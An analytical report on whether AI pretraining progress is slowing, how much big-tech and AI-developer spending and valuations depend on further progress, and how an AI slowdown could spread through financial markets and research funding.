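From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 16%. Judging by the old scaling law, that is too much to come from more text and bigger models alone. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a trillion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens could lower its loss by only 3.4%, even with unlimited parameters and text. The comparison is rough, because code is more predictable than web text and leaves a different amount of room for improvement. Still, OpenAI most likely also changed its methods or the quality of its data, which are the ways around a shortage of text.

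Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said, according to 机器之心. A training run of 10²⁶ operations requires about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, or about 41 trillion at five times the recommended ratio of text to parameters. Both amounts are well within the estimated stock of 300 trillion. The forecast that text will run out around 2028 assumes that training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, but a developer that improves its models without much larger training runs does not need that growth.

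None of this evidence shows what happens when human text runs out. OpenAI did not say how much text its models read, how much of that text other models had written, or how much computing power each run took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see the loss plotted against that computing power. If OpenAI still has plenty of unread text, its progress is weak evidence of what will happen when that text runs out. The evidence refutes the claim that pretraining had already stalled by 2026, but only weakens the claim that it will stall later.

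It also shows how one substitute can compensate when another falls short. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a jump to match the sudden fall in loss. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. This seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when most of the progress came from reinforcement learning. Progress would stall only if both routes, lowering loss and making better use of extra output, failed at about the same time.

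Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would enter that range in two to three months at the 2026 pace, or in about a year and a half at the old pace. A return to the old pace would favour the catching-up explanation. If loss stopped falling in 2027, the cause would be hard to identify, because developers could have decided to wait rather than run short of text. Pachocki has proposed that developers hold their models at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor them better, and on 30 November Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

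## How far AI spending depends on further progress

AI progress could slow without a collapse in funding if developers can earn back the cost of the data centres by selling today's models to more people. But if recovering that cost depends on models that do not exist yet, a slowdown would give investors good reason to withdraw.

### The size of the bet

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Three of the four have raised their spending plans for the year since January, and Microsoft's plans are well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

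| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Totals vary with what analysts count. FactSet's July estimate for 2026 was close to $800 billion because it included finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Some of the money has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion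 went to its cloud business.

A large part of the spending goes to the chipmaker Nvidia. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, and data centres supplied about 93% of it, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These sales indicate how much other companies are spending on chips, but not whether the chips will pay for themselves. The revenue of companies that sell AI to final customers is a better guide to that.

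| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | 12 times | Nearly 3 times |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation sought in November | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The Anthropic results come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue and both valuations come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's loss comes from Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

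The two companies' finances are very different. Anthropic's loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and that the Wall Street Journal described it as "far off from profitability". OpenAI's forward-looking figures should also be treated with caution, because Landymore reports that in October it put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

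Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue. Its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit more than covers the first year of commitments but not the rest, so Anthropic can meet them all only if its revenue keeps growing.

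### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the four big spenders could pay for their data centres out of what their other businesses earned. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. A year later it was $62 billion, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. A fine from the European Commission contributed to Alphabet's shortfall.

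Companies therefore borrow more. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026), a long attack on the AI boom by an economist at Delft University of Technology, describes the main ways they do so. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020, and Morgan Stanley expected them to sell $400 billion in 2026. Builders with weaker credit borrow from private credit funds, which pool money from insurers, banks and individual savers and lend it directly to companies. These lenders expect the technology companies' rent to repay the loans.

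Leases let a company use a data centre without paying for it up front. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion, other investors will supply the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. This keeps much of the cost out of Meta's capital expenditure, but Meta still has to pay the rent. Oracle has gone much further, and Storm said in April that it had $100 billion in project debt and $248 billion in lease obligations, largely to serve one customer, OpenAI.

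Some suppliers also fund their customers. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion, of which $50 billion came from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. In return, OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud and to buy a large amount of Nvidia computing power. Storm says that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI either listing its shares by the end of 2026 or achieving artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI has since put off its listing until 2027, so unless the two companies have changed the terms, that $35 billion now depends on OpenAI achieving artificial general intelligence.

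Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. The chips and computing power are real, and a supplier may have good reasons to back a promising customer. But the deals make the supplier's revenue a less reliable sign of demand, and if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the investment and the sales. Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It owes them at least $269 billion for computing power, and all three resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

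### What a year of spending has to earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the data centres need. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance, and all of it goes into AI. Suppose they divide it as Alphabet divided its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, with 65% going on servers and networking and 35% on data centres. Alphabet expects the data centres to last between seven and 40 years, so take 20. Spreading each cost evenly over the life of the asset gives a yearly depreciation charge of

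D = 0.65 × I / L + 0.35 × I / 20

where I is the investment and L is the life of the servers in years. If the servers last six years, D is $92 billion. If they last three, it is $171 billion.

Revenue also has to cover running costs, such as electricity, staff and research, and leave a profit. If running costs take a share c of revenue and the operating margin is m, the yearly revenue needed is

R = D / (1 − c − m)

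The table assumes that running costs take 40% of revenue, which is a guess. The middle row uses Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%.

| Operating margin | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (break-even) | $153 billion | $285 billion |
| 15% | $204 billion | $380 billion |
| 30% | $306 billion | $570 billion |

At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year, about half of the $204 billion in the middle row. The real gap for 2026 is smaller, because other companies sell AI too and the data centres are also used for ordinary cloud services and for selecting advertisements. Cloud companies' sales to AI developers don't narrow the gap. Anthropic, for example, pays Amazon for computing power with money from its own customers or investors, so counting both companies' revenue would count some of the same dollars twice.

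The table covers only one year of investment. If the four companies spent $730 billion again in 2027 and in 2028, three years' worth of equipment would be in use at once, and the revenue needed at a 15% margin would triple to about $610 billion, or $1.14 trillion if the servers last three years. Today's revenue is fairly close to the amount that would justify one year of building with long-lived chips, but far below the amount that would justify the pace of building the companies plan.

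### How long a chip lasts

Assuming a shorter life for the chips nearly doubles the revenue needed, so the two sides argue fiercely about how long they last. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years. Storm puts their economic life at two to three years, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive and constant heat wears them out. He cites a failure rate of 9% a year in Meta's data centres.

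If 9% of the surviving chips fail each year, 75% still work after three years and 57% after six. Assuming a three-year life is therefore justified only if old chips become uneconomic while most of them still work.

Once a company has bought a chip, it makes sense to keep running it as long as customers pay more for its output than its electricity and upkeep cost. At present they probably do, because computing power is scarce enough that companies can still sell the output of four-year-old chips. Anthropic told investors that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on this.

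If demand weakened, rental prices would fall, and the oldest chips, which use the most electricity per unit of work, would be the first to lose money. The six-year figure therefore depends partly on the boom continuing. In the example, choosing six years over three adds $79 billion a year to reported profits at first. But if the chips became worthless after three years, their owners would have to write off the other half of the cost, about $237 billion, probably when revenue was also disappointing.

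### More users or better models

Part of the missing revenue could come from wider use of existing models. Storm quotes Anthropic research that found Claude could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, but that actual use covered only about a third. Taken at face value, these figures mean that use in these jobs could almost triple without a better model. The 90% is generous, however, because a task counts if an AI tool could halve the time it takes, and a tool can do that in a test without being reliable enough for an office to adopt it.

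Spending per customer is very uneven. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000, but business users who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Storm cites a figure of 70 million office workers in the United States. If all of them had subscriptions at $75 a month, the revenue would be $63 billion a year, less than a third of the $204 billion that 2026's data centres alone might need.

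Cloud companies have another source of income that doesn't depend on AI gaining new abilities. Amazon reports that customers who invest in AI also buy more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking. It believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also describes strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft.

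Other evidence ties revenue to better models. OpenAI's sales picked up in the third quarter as demand grew for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames partly on users' dislike of several Claude models at a time when OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. Customers move towards whichever model is better. But this evidence only covers how the two companies divide the market, so we cannot use it to estimate how much the whole market would shrink or grow if every developer stopped improving at once.

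The developers' own plans depend on progress more openly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to sell millions of autonomous workers that handle assignments lasting weeks. Two working weeks is 80 hours, about three times the length of the longest tasks that METR finds public models complete half the time. At the current rate of doubling, models would complete 80-hour tasks half the time in less than six months, though reliable success would take longer and open-ended work longer still. If progress stalled, they would not reach that length. Mowshowitz, who also read the filing, describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

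The valuations indicate roughly how much growth investors already assume. Suppose people who buy Anthropic shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion want a return of 10% a year for five years, and the market then values the company at 25 times its annual profit. After five years, the company would have to be worth $2.25 trillion and earn $90 billion a year. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need about $360 billion in annual revenue, 5.3 times its third-quarter pace. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would need about $320 billion, or eight times its pace.

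If both companies kept growing by nearly half every quarter, they would reach those levels in about 15 months, so the valuations are not absurd. But that much revenue is hard to reach at $75 a month. Most of the growth would have to come from programmers, or from office workers whose employers pay far more because an agent does a large part of the job. Customers are unlikely to pay that much for agents if someone still has to check most of their work, so the companies' revenue depends directly on whether the forecast is right about accuracy and long tasks.

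### Cheap rivals

AI use could grow quickly and still leave frontier developers short of money. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and recovers the cost by charging more than it costs to run the model. Suppose it charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to run, and another company then releases an open model that can do the same job. Anyone with the right chips can now offer the job for $4, so the first developer has to cut its price and loses the $6 it was using to cover training. Customers are better off and probably use more AI, and cloud companies still sell the computing power.

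Frontier developers have so far avoided this by taking on jobs that cheaper models cannot do. If their models stopped improving when open models were nine months behind, the open models would catch up in nine months. A stall would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI even if no customer stopped using AI, much as in GO-Science's "Open Frontier" scenario.

Prices are already under some pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Anthropic also told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If every customer switched, they would have to run two thirds more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same. So far, growth in use has easily made up for lower prices.

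Storm expects a price war that no developer can win. In April he listed Chinese models that performed about as well as Claude at programming for a fraction of the price. One of them, GLM-5, cost about a sixth as much as American equivalents. He also states that Chinese open models had reached 67% of global AI usage. That figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. It leaves out most people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly, so it greatly overstates the Chinese share. Since April, Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased their revenue by nearly half in a single quarter, which suggests that a price war is not yet ruining them.

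### Testing the sceptical case

Storm's larger argument is that, even without a price war, he expects AI's net effect on productivity to be too small to justify the spending, because workers spend part of the time it saves them supervising it, correcting its errors and repairing poor code. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which about 80% of those actively using generative AI saw no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Firms that see no benefit will eventually stop paying for AI, even if AI sales are strong this quarter.

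Current measurements contradict several of the technical claims he uses to support this. He writes that language models "cannot reason", citing the Apple puzzle study by Shojaee and colleagues, but models have since proved open problems in mathematics, so that claim is wrong. He also calls hallucination a structural property that scaling cannot solve. But models can decline to answer or check a source, and on Artificial Analysis' legal tasks the best system now makes only about three material errors of this kind in every 100 documents. Even if hallucination never disappears, the error rate can be low enough for a great deal of paid work.

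Storm's argument is stronger for work that lacks a clear answer. He notes that the best AI system completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance jobs. That figure predates GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models and is surely out of date, but the general finding partly holds. In November, none of six leading models completed any of the research group Epoch AI's tasks to the standard it sets for its own staff. If AI remains unable to do this kind of work, people will have to keep supervising it, and Storm's argument about the hidden cost of supervision will apply to many well-paid jobs.

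Storm's financial claims about Anthropic have not held up. In April he repeated an estimate by the commentator Ed Zitron that the company spent between $3 and $20 to earn each dollar. Its third-quarter filing implies that it spent about $1.03, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Storm also said Anthropic's funds were drying up, but Mowshowitz estimates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of that. Storm's prediction that OpenAI's cash would not last through 2027 may yet prove right. OpenAI has completed the first $11 billion of a new funding round, about as much as it lost from operations in one quarter.

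Those who defend the spending can reply that the survey mostly covers years before capable agents existed, and that companies rarely increase their spending this fast on something useless. They can also point out that a developer could respond to a stall by spending less on training, and for a while keep more of what it earns from existing models. This second argument is good for a developer with few fixed costs, but much weaker if the developer has already promised to pay for years of computing power, or if open models catch up and force its prices down.

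How much the bet depends on further progress therefore varies by company. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could rent out their data centres to run whatever models customers prefer, including cheap open ones, and they have other profitable businesses. A slowdown would leave them with expensive equipment and lower returns, but it probably wouldn't endanger them. Meta needs AI to become cheaper as well as better. It calls its Muse models very compute-intensive and expects to run them ten times more efficiently within a year, which would make them profitable once enough revenue comes in. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose, because their valuations and commitments require several times their present revenue and their prices depend on staying ahead. The cloud companies share that risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised them hundreds of billions of dollars.

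## How a slowdown would spread through markets and back into research

A slowdown would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as investors expected less growth, even while their sales were still rising. The damage could then spread to their suppliers, the suppliers' lenders, and households that own the shares.

### From a disappointing model to a cancelled order

The first evidence of a slowdown would probably be a major release that improved on its predecessor by less than people expected. One release would be weak evidence, because the developer may have trained a smaller model to save money or withheld a better one. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run could leave a gap in its release record even if the technology is improving as fast as before.

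Investors may react before a slowdown is proven. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) points out that AI companies often trade at prices that imply high growth in future earnings. By the earlier calculation, Anthropic would need about $360 billion of annual revenue in five years to justify its $1.4 trillion valuation. If investors came to expect $180 billion instead, the company would be worth half as much. They would probably also pay a lower multiple for slower growth. At 15 times profit instead of 25, the valuation would fall by 70% in total, to about $420 billion, even though investors would still expect revenue to reach more than two and a half times its present level.

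Raising money then gets harder. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue new shares equal to about 4% of the company at the higher valuation and 12% at the lower one.

Borrowing costs matter less to the largest companies. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the big cloud companies' AI-related bond sales to more than double this year, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with strong credit ratings. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion would cost about $3 billion a year, which is little compared with the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. Alphabet and Microsoft would cut back because of lower expected returns, not because of the interest.

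A specialised data-centre builder can absorb much smaller losses. If it borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion site, a 20% fall in the site's value wipes out the owners' $2 billion, and lenders may refuse to renew the loan.

Chip makers would see the sharpest fall in orders, because their sales depend on how fast their customers expand. Suppose a cloud company owns a million chips, replaces a sixth of them each year, and wants to own 50% more next year. It orders about 667,000. If it decides that 20% more is enough, it orders 367,000, or 45% fewer, and if it stops expanding altogether, its orders fall by 75%. Orders could fall this much even if people used as much AI as ever. Nvidia has few sales outside data centres to offset such a fall.

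Deals in which suppliers fund their own customers would add to the losses. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarise an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If one of these companies got into trouble, its supplier would lose sales and its investment, and the debt behind the deals would also lose value.

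### Who would lose and who would gain

OpenAI is the most exposed of the large developers to a slowdown, since it spends about two dollars for every dollar it takes in and must raise the difference. Oracle would be nearly as exposed, because it has borrowed and signed leases largely to serve OpenAI.

The losses could also reach businesses unrelated to AI. Vamvakidis and Wu describe private lending funds that have promised to lend on demand. In a crisis, many borrowers would ask for that money at once, when the funds were short of cash, and other companies would find it harder to borrow. Pension funds and insurers have put more into assets that are hard to sell quickly, and they increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so many of them might have to sell at the same time.

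The IMF warned in January that a correction could spread beyond AI companies and erode household wealth, as Mint's *IMF cautions on AI, raises India FY26 forecast* (2026) reported. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, calculated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Growth in American consumer spending would fall by 3.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 cents less spending for each dollar of wealth lost. That would take about two percentage points off economic growth, before any cut in investment. Share prices have moved since, so the dollar amounts are out of date, but a fall in household spending would still affect the economy far more than cuts to the AI companies' own payrolls.

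Countries that make the hardware would also suffer. In *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, Lawder (2026) names South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the suppliers whose growth forecasts the IMF has raised because of AI investment. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Most of its customers' orders are for expansion, which a slowdown would cut first.

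Buyers of computing power would gain, because a bankrupt builder's chips still work and the next owner can rent them out for less. Suppose a chip cost $30,000, has three years of useful life left, and takes $3,000 a year to run. The first owner needs $13,000 a year to break even. Someone who buys it from the administrators for $9,000 needs only $6,000. University laboratories, start-ups and firms that run open models could then afford work that is too expensive today. Similarly, after the telecoms crash of 2001, Google and others bought unused fibre-optic cable cheaply.

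In a slump, Anthropic would pay less for short-term computing power but would still owe the agreed price on its long contracts.

### Official estimates of the damage

The newest official figure comes from a scenario in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, in which AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn far less than investors hoped, and confidence collapses. Investment falls in the United States, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast.

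If world growth in 2028 would otherwise match the 3.4% the IMF expects for 2027, the bust would cut it to about 2.1%. That would be a severe slowdown, somewhat worse than the correction in GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, but world output would still grow, unlike in 2009 and 2020.

The scenario does not require a technical stall, since cheap competition could also cut AI companies' profits. The IMF also noted that an out-of-control AI system or a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack could shake investors' confidence, so a crash could even result from AI becoming too capable to manage.

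The IMF's central forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. It still expects world growth to rise from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027, partly because it also assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. So the IMF does not think weaker AI demand must cause a crisis. An abrupt slowdown would be harder to absorb because so much money is involved. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, according to 凤凰网, that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of its output each year. Halving that would remove spending worth about 1.8% of American output, although part of the loss would fall on the countries that make the chips.

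Vamvakidis and Wu also report the IMF's test of the world's banks. In an adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The 22% shows how much of the banking system has little room for a large shock of any kind, at a time when heavy debts leave governments less able to help. It is not an estimate of what an AI crash would do, because Vamvakidis and Wu do not tie the scenario to AI.

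The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published that December, concentrated on share prices, which in the United States were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, puts more weight on the financing. It describes the deals as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. But it also records that investors' expectations of AI earnings had swung repeatedly since July, with only limited effects on other markets.

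The European Central Bank similarly warned in its November 2025 *Financial Stability Review* that sentiment could turn abruptly if AI companies' earnings disappointed. Euro-area investment funds own a great deal of American technology stock, and some might have to sell quickly if their investors asked for their money back.

Those who think the danger is overstated point to the large technology companies' cash, but that argument is weaker than it was. The big cloud companies had plenty of cash when the boom began, as Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer of the ratings agency Moody's, said. Since then, the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders has dropped by 70% in a year.

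### What past scares show

Investors have already had several frights about AI. The table shows how far Nvidia's shares fell in three of them.

| Scare | Fall in Nvidia's shares | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that scaling was failing, November 2024 | About 5% in just over a week | A day for most of it |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | 17% in one day | Until June 2025 |
| GPT-5 and the MIT report, August 2025 | 3.5% in one day | About a week |

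Only the first was about a technical stall at the largest scale. On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Nvidia's shares fell only modestly, and partly because of separate reports that its new servers were overheating.

The reports were accurate about pretraining at OpenAI. The company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss then barely improved for most of that year. But OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models, reinforcement learning, and it announced o3 only six weeks after the first story. Anyone who sold because pretraining had stalled wrongly assumed that AI progress had stalled too.

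The DeepSeek scare was much larger, but it was about cheap progress. The Chinese company released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. It had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 3%. Nvidia regained about half of the loss the next day and most of the rest by mid-February, before worries about American tariffs pushed its value down again.

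DeepSeek's model was as good as it appeared, but investors were wrong to conclude that it would reduce demand for chips. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39 billion at the time of the scare to $116 billion in November 2026. The worry that rivals can copy a frontier model's abilities at low cost was better founded, and it still applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

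GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many users. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said investors were overexcited about AI. *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. On 19 August, shares in the software company Palantir fell by 9% and the Nasdaq fell by about 1.5%. The Nasdaq reached a new record in September.

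GPT-5's time horizon was in line with METR's existing trend, so the model was not a sign of a stall. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which made it a poor test of what a larger run could do. The 95% figure was weak evidence too. It came from interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of about 300 public projects, and it counted a pilot as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profits. Employees at over 90% of the companies in the survey regularly used their own AI tools. Since then, customers have increased their spending on Anthropic's models twelvefold in a year, which would be unlikely if 95% of companies were gaining nothing from AI.

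The nearest equivalent in 2026 came in mid-October. Chip shares fell, as did the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to list their shares. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 attributes the fall to higher borrowing costs and doubts about the AI developers' profits. Nobody had reported that the models had stopped improving, and METR's results the following month showed no slowdown. These events resemble the later steps of the forecast, but without the technical failure that is supposed to cause them.

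These recoveries are limited evidence of how markets would respond to a real stall. Prices recovered partly because better models or higher sales soon followed, and a real stall would not bring better models. The episodes do show that investors are poor judges of AI progress. They barely reacted when pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, and reacted most strongly to a model that made progress cheaper. Share prices could therefore crash without a stall, or take months to reflect one.

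### Whether less money would slow progress

Researchers often measure progress by effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with how efficiently the training method uses it. Its yearly growth is the product of three factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips deliver roughly 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, so spending must have grown about 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms also make a given amount of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiples, spending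 accounts for 47% of that growth, algorithms for 41% and chips for 12%.

The table shows what would remain if spending stopped growing. Its last column assumes that growth in METR's time horizon speeds up or slows down in proportion to growth in effective compute.

| Case | Spending | Algorithms | Effective compute, per year | Share of present pace | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
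| Present trend | × 3.6 | × 3 | × 15 | 100% | 3.6 months |
| Flat spending | × 1 | × 3 | × 4.2 | 53% | 6.8 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve half as fast | × 1 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 | 33% | 11 months |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve faster | × 1 | × 5 | × 7 | 72% | 5 months |
| Spending halves in a year | × 0.5 | × 3 | × 2.1 | 27% | 13 months |

With flat spending, progress would continue at about half its present pace. Horizons would double about every seven months, the rate METR measured in early 2025, when few people thought AI had stalled. Less money would slow progress rather than stop it. Even halving the budget once would delay progress by only about six months, because effective compute doubles in that time at 4.2-fold growth a year.

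The result depends heavily on the figure for algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, though it could be anywhere from five to 14. If spending stayed flat, progress would continue at 61% of its present pace with a five-month halving time, and at 42% with a 14-month one. The estimates also describe pretraining, whereas much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

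#### Whether algorithms need money too

The most important assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of released models. If a company cut that budget, it would find fewer improvements. Some improvements also matter only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from changes that help more as training runs grow. Those changes would yield less if computing power stayed flat.

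AI systems that do research could make up part of the loss. Algorithms would have to improve nearly elevenfold a year to offset flat spending completely, a little more than twice the present rate on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic's recent speed-up, which METR tentatively credited mostly to AI, was about that large. If other developers could get the same speed-up with the chips they already have, a freeze in spending might barely slow progress. But Anthropic achieved it while its computing power was still growing, and METR was unsure how large the speed-up was.

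Whether more AI researchers can replace chips is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two conflicting estimates, based on spending and staff data from four AI developers. In one, companies could replace computing power with research labour fairly easily. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, they could hardly do so at all. If the second estimate is right, a loss of funding would slow algorithmic progress as well as training runs, and the case with 33% of the present pace is closer to the truth.

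#### What would soften the loss

The chips that companies already own would keep running. Suppose spending on chips has been growing 1.8-fold a year, close to the recent rate, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before. If spending then stays flat for a year, the industry's total computing power still grows by 84%, compared with about 150% on the old trend. If companies halve their spending, it grows by 42%, and if they buy nothing, they lose only the chips that break down. The table of growth rates above therefore understates growth in the first year or two. Data centres also take years to build, so projects already under way would keep adding capacity after new funding stopped.

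Chip rents would fall as well, so the same training budget would buy more computing power. Developers might also shift chips from serving customers to research, though a company short of cash would be tempted to do the opposite.

Scarcity gives researchers a reason to look for savings. DeepSeek trained its models on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls, and its engineers worked hard to use them efficiently. But one example does not show that scarcity speeds up progress overall, and DeepSeek's leader, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was the company's main problem.

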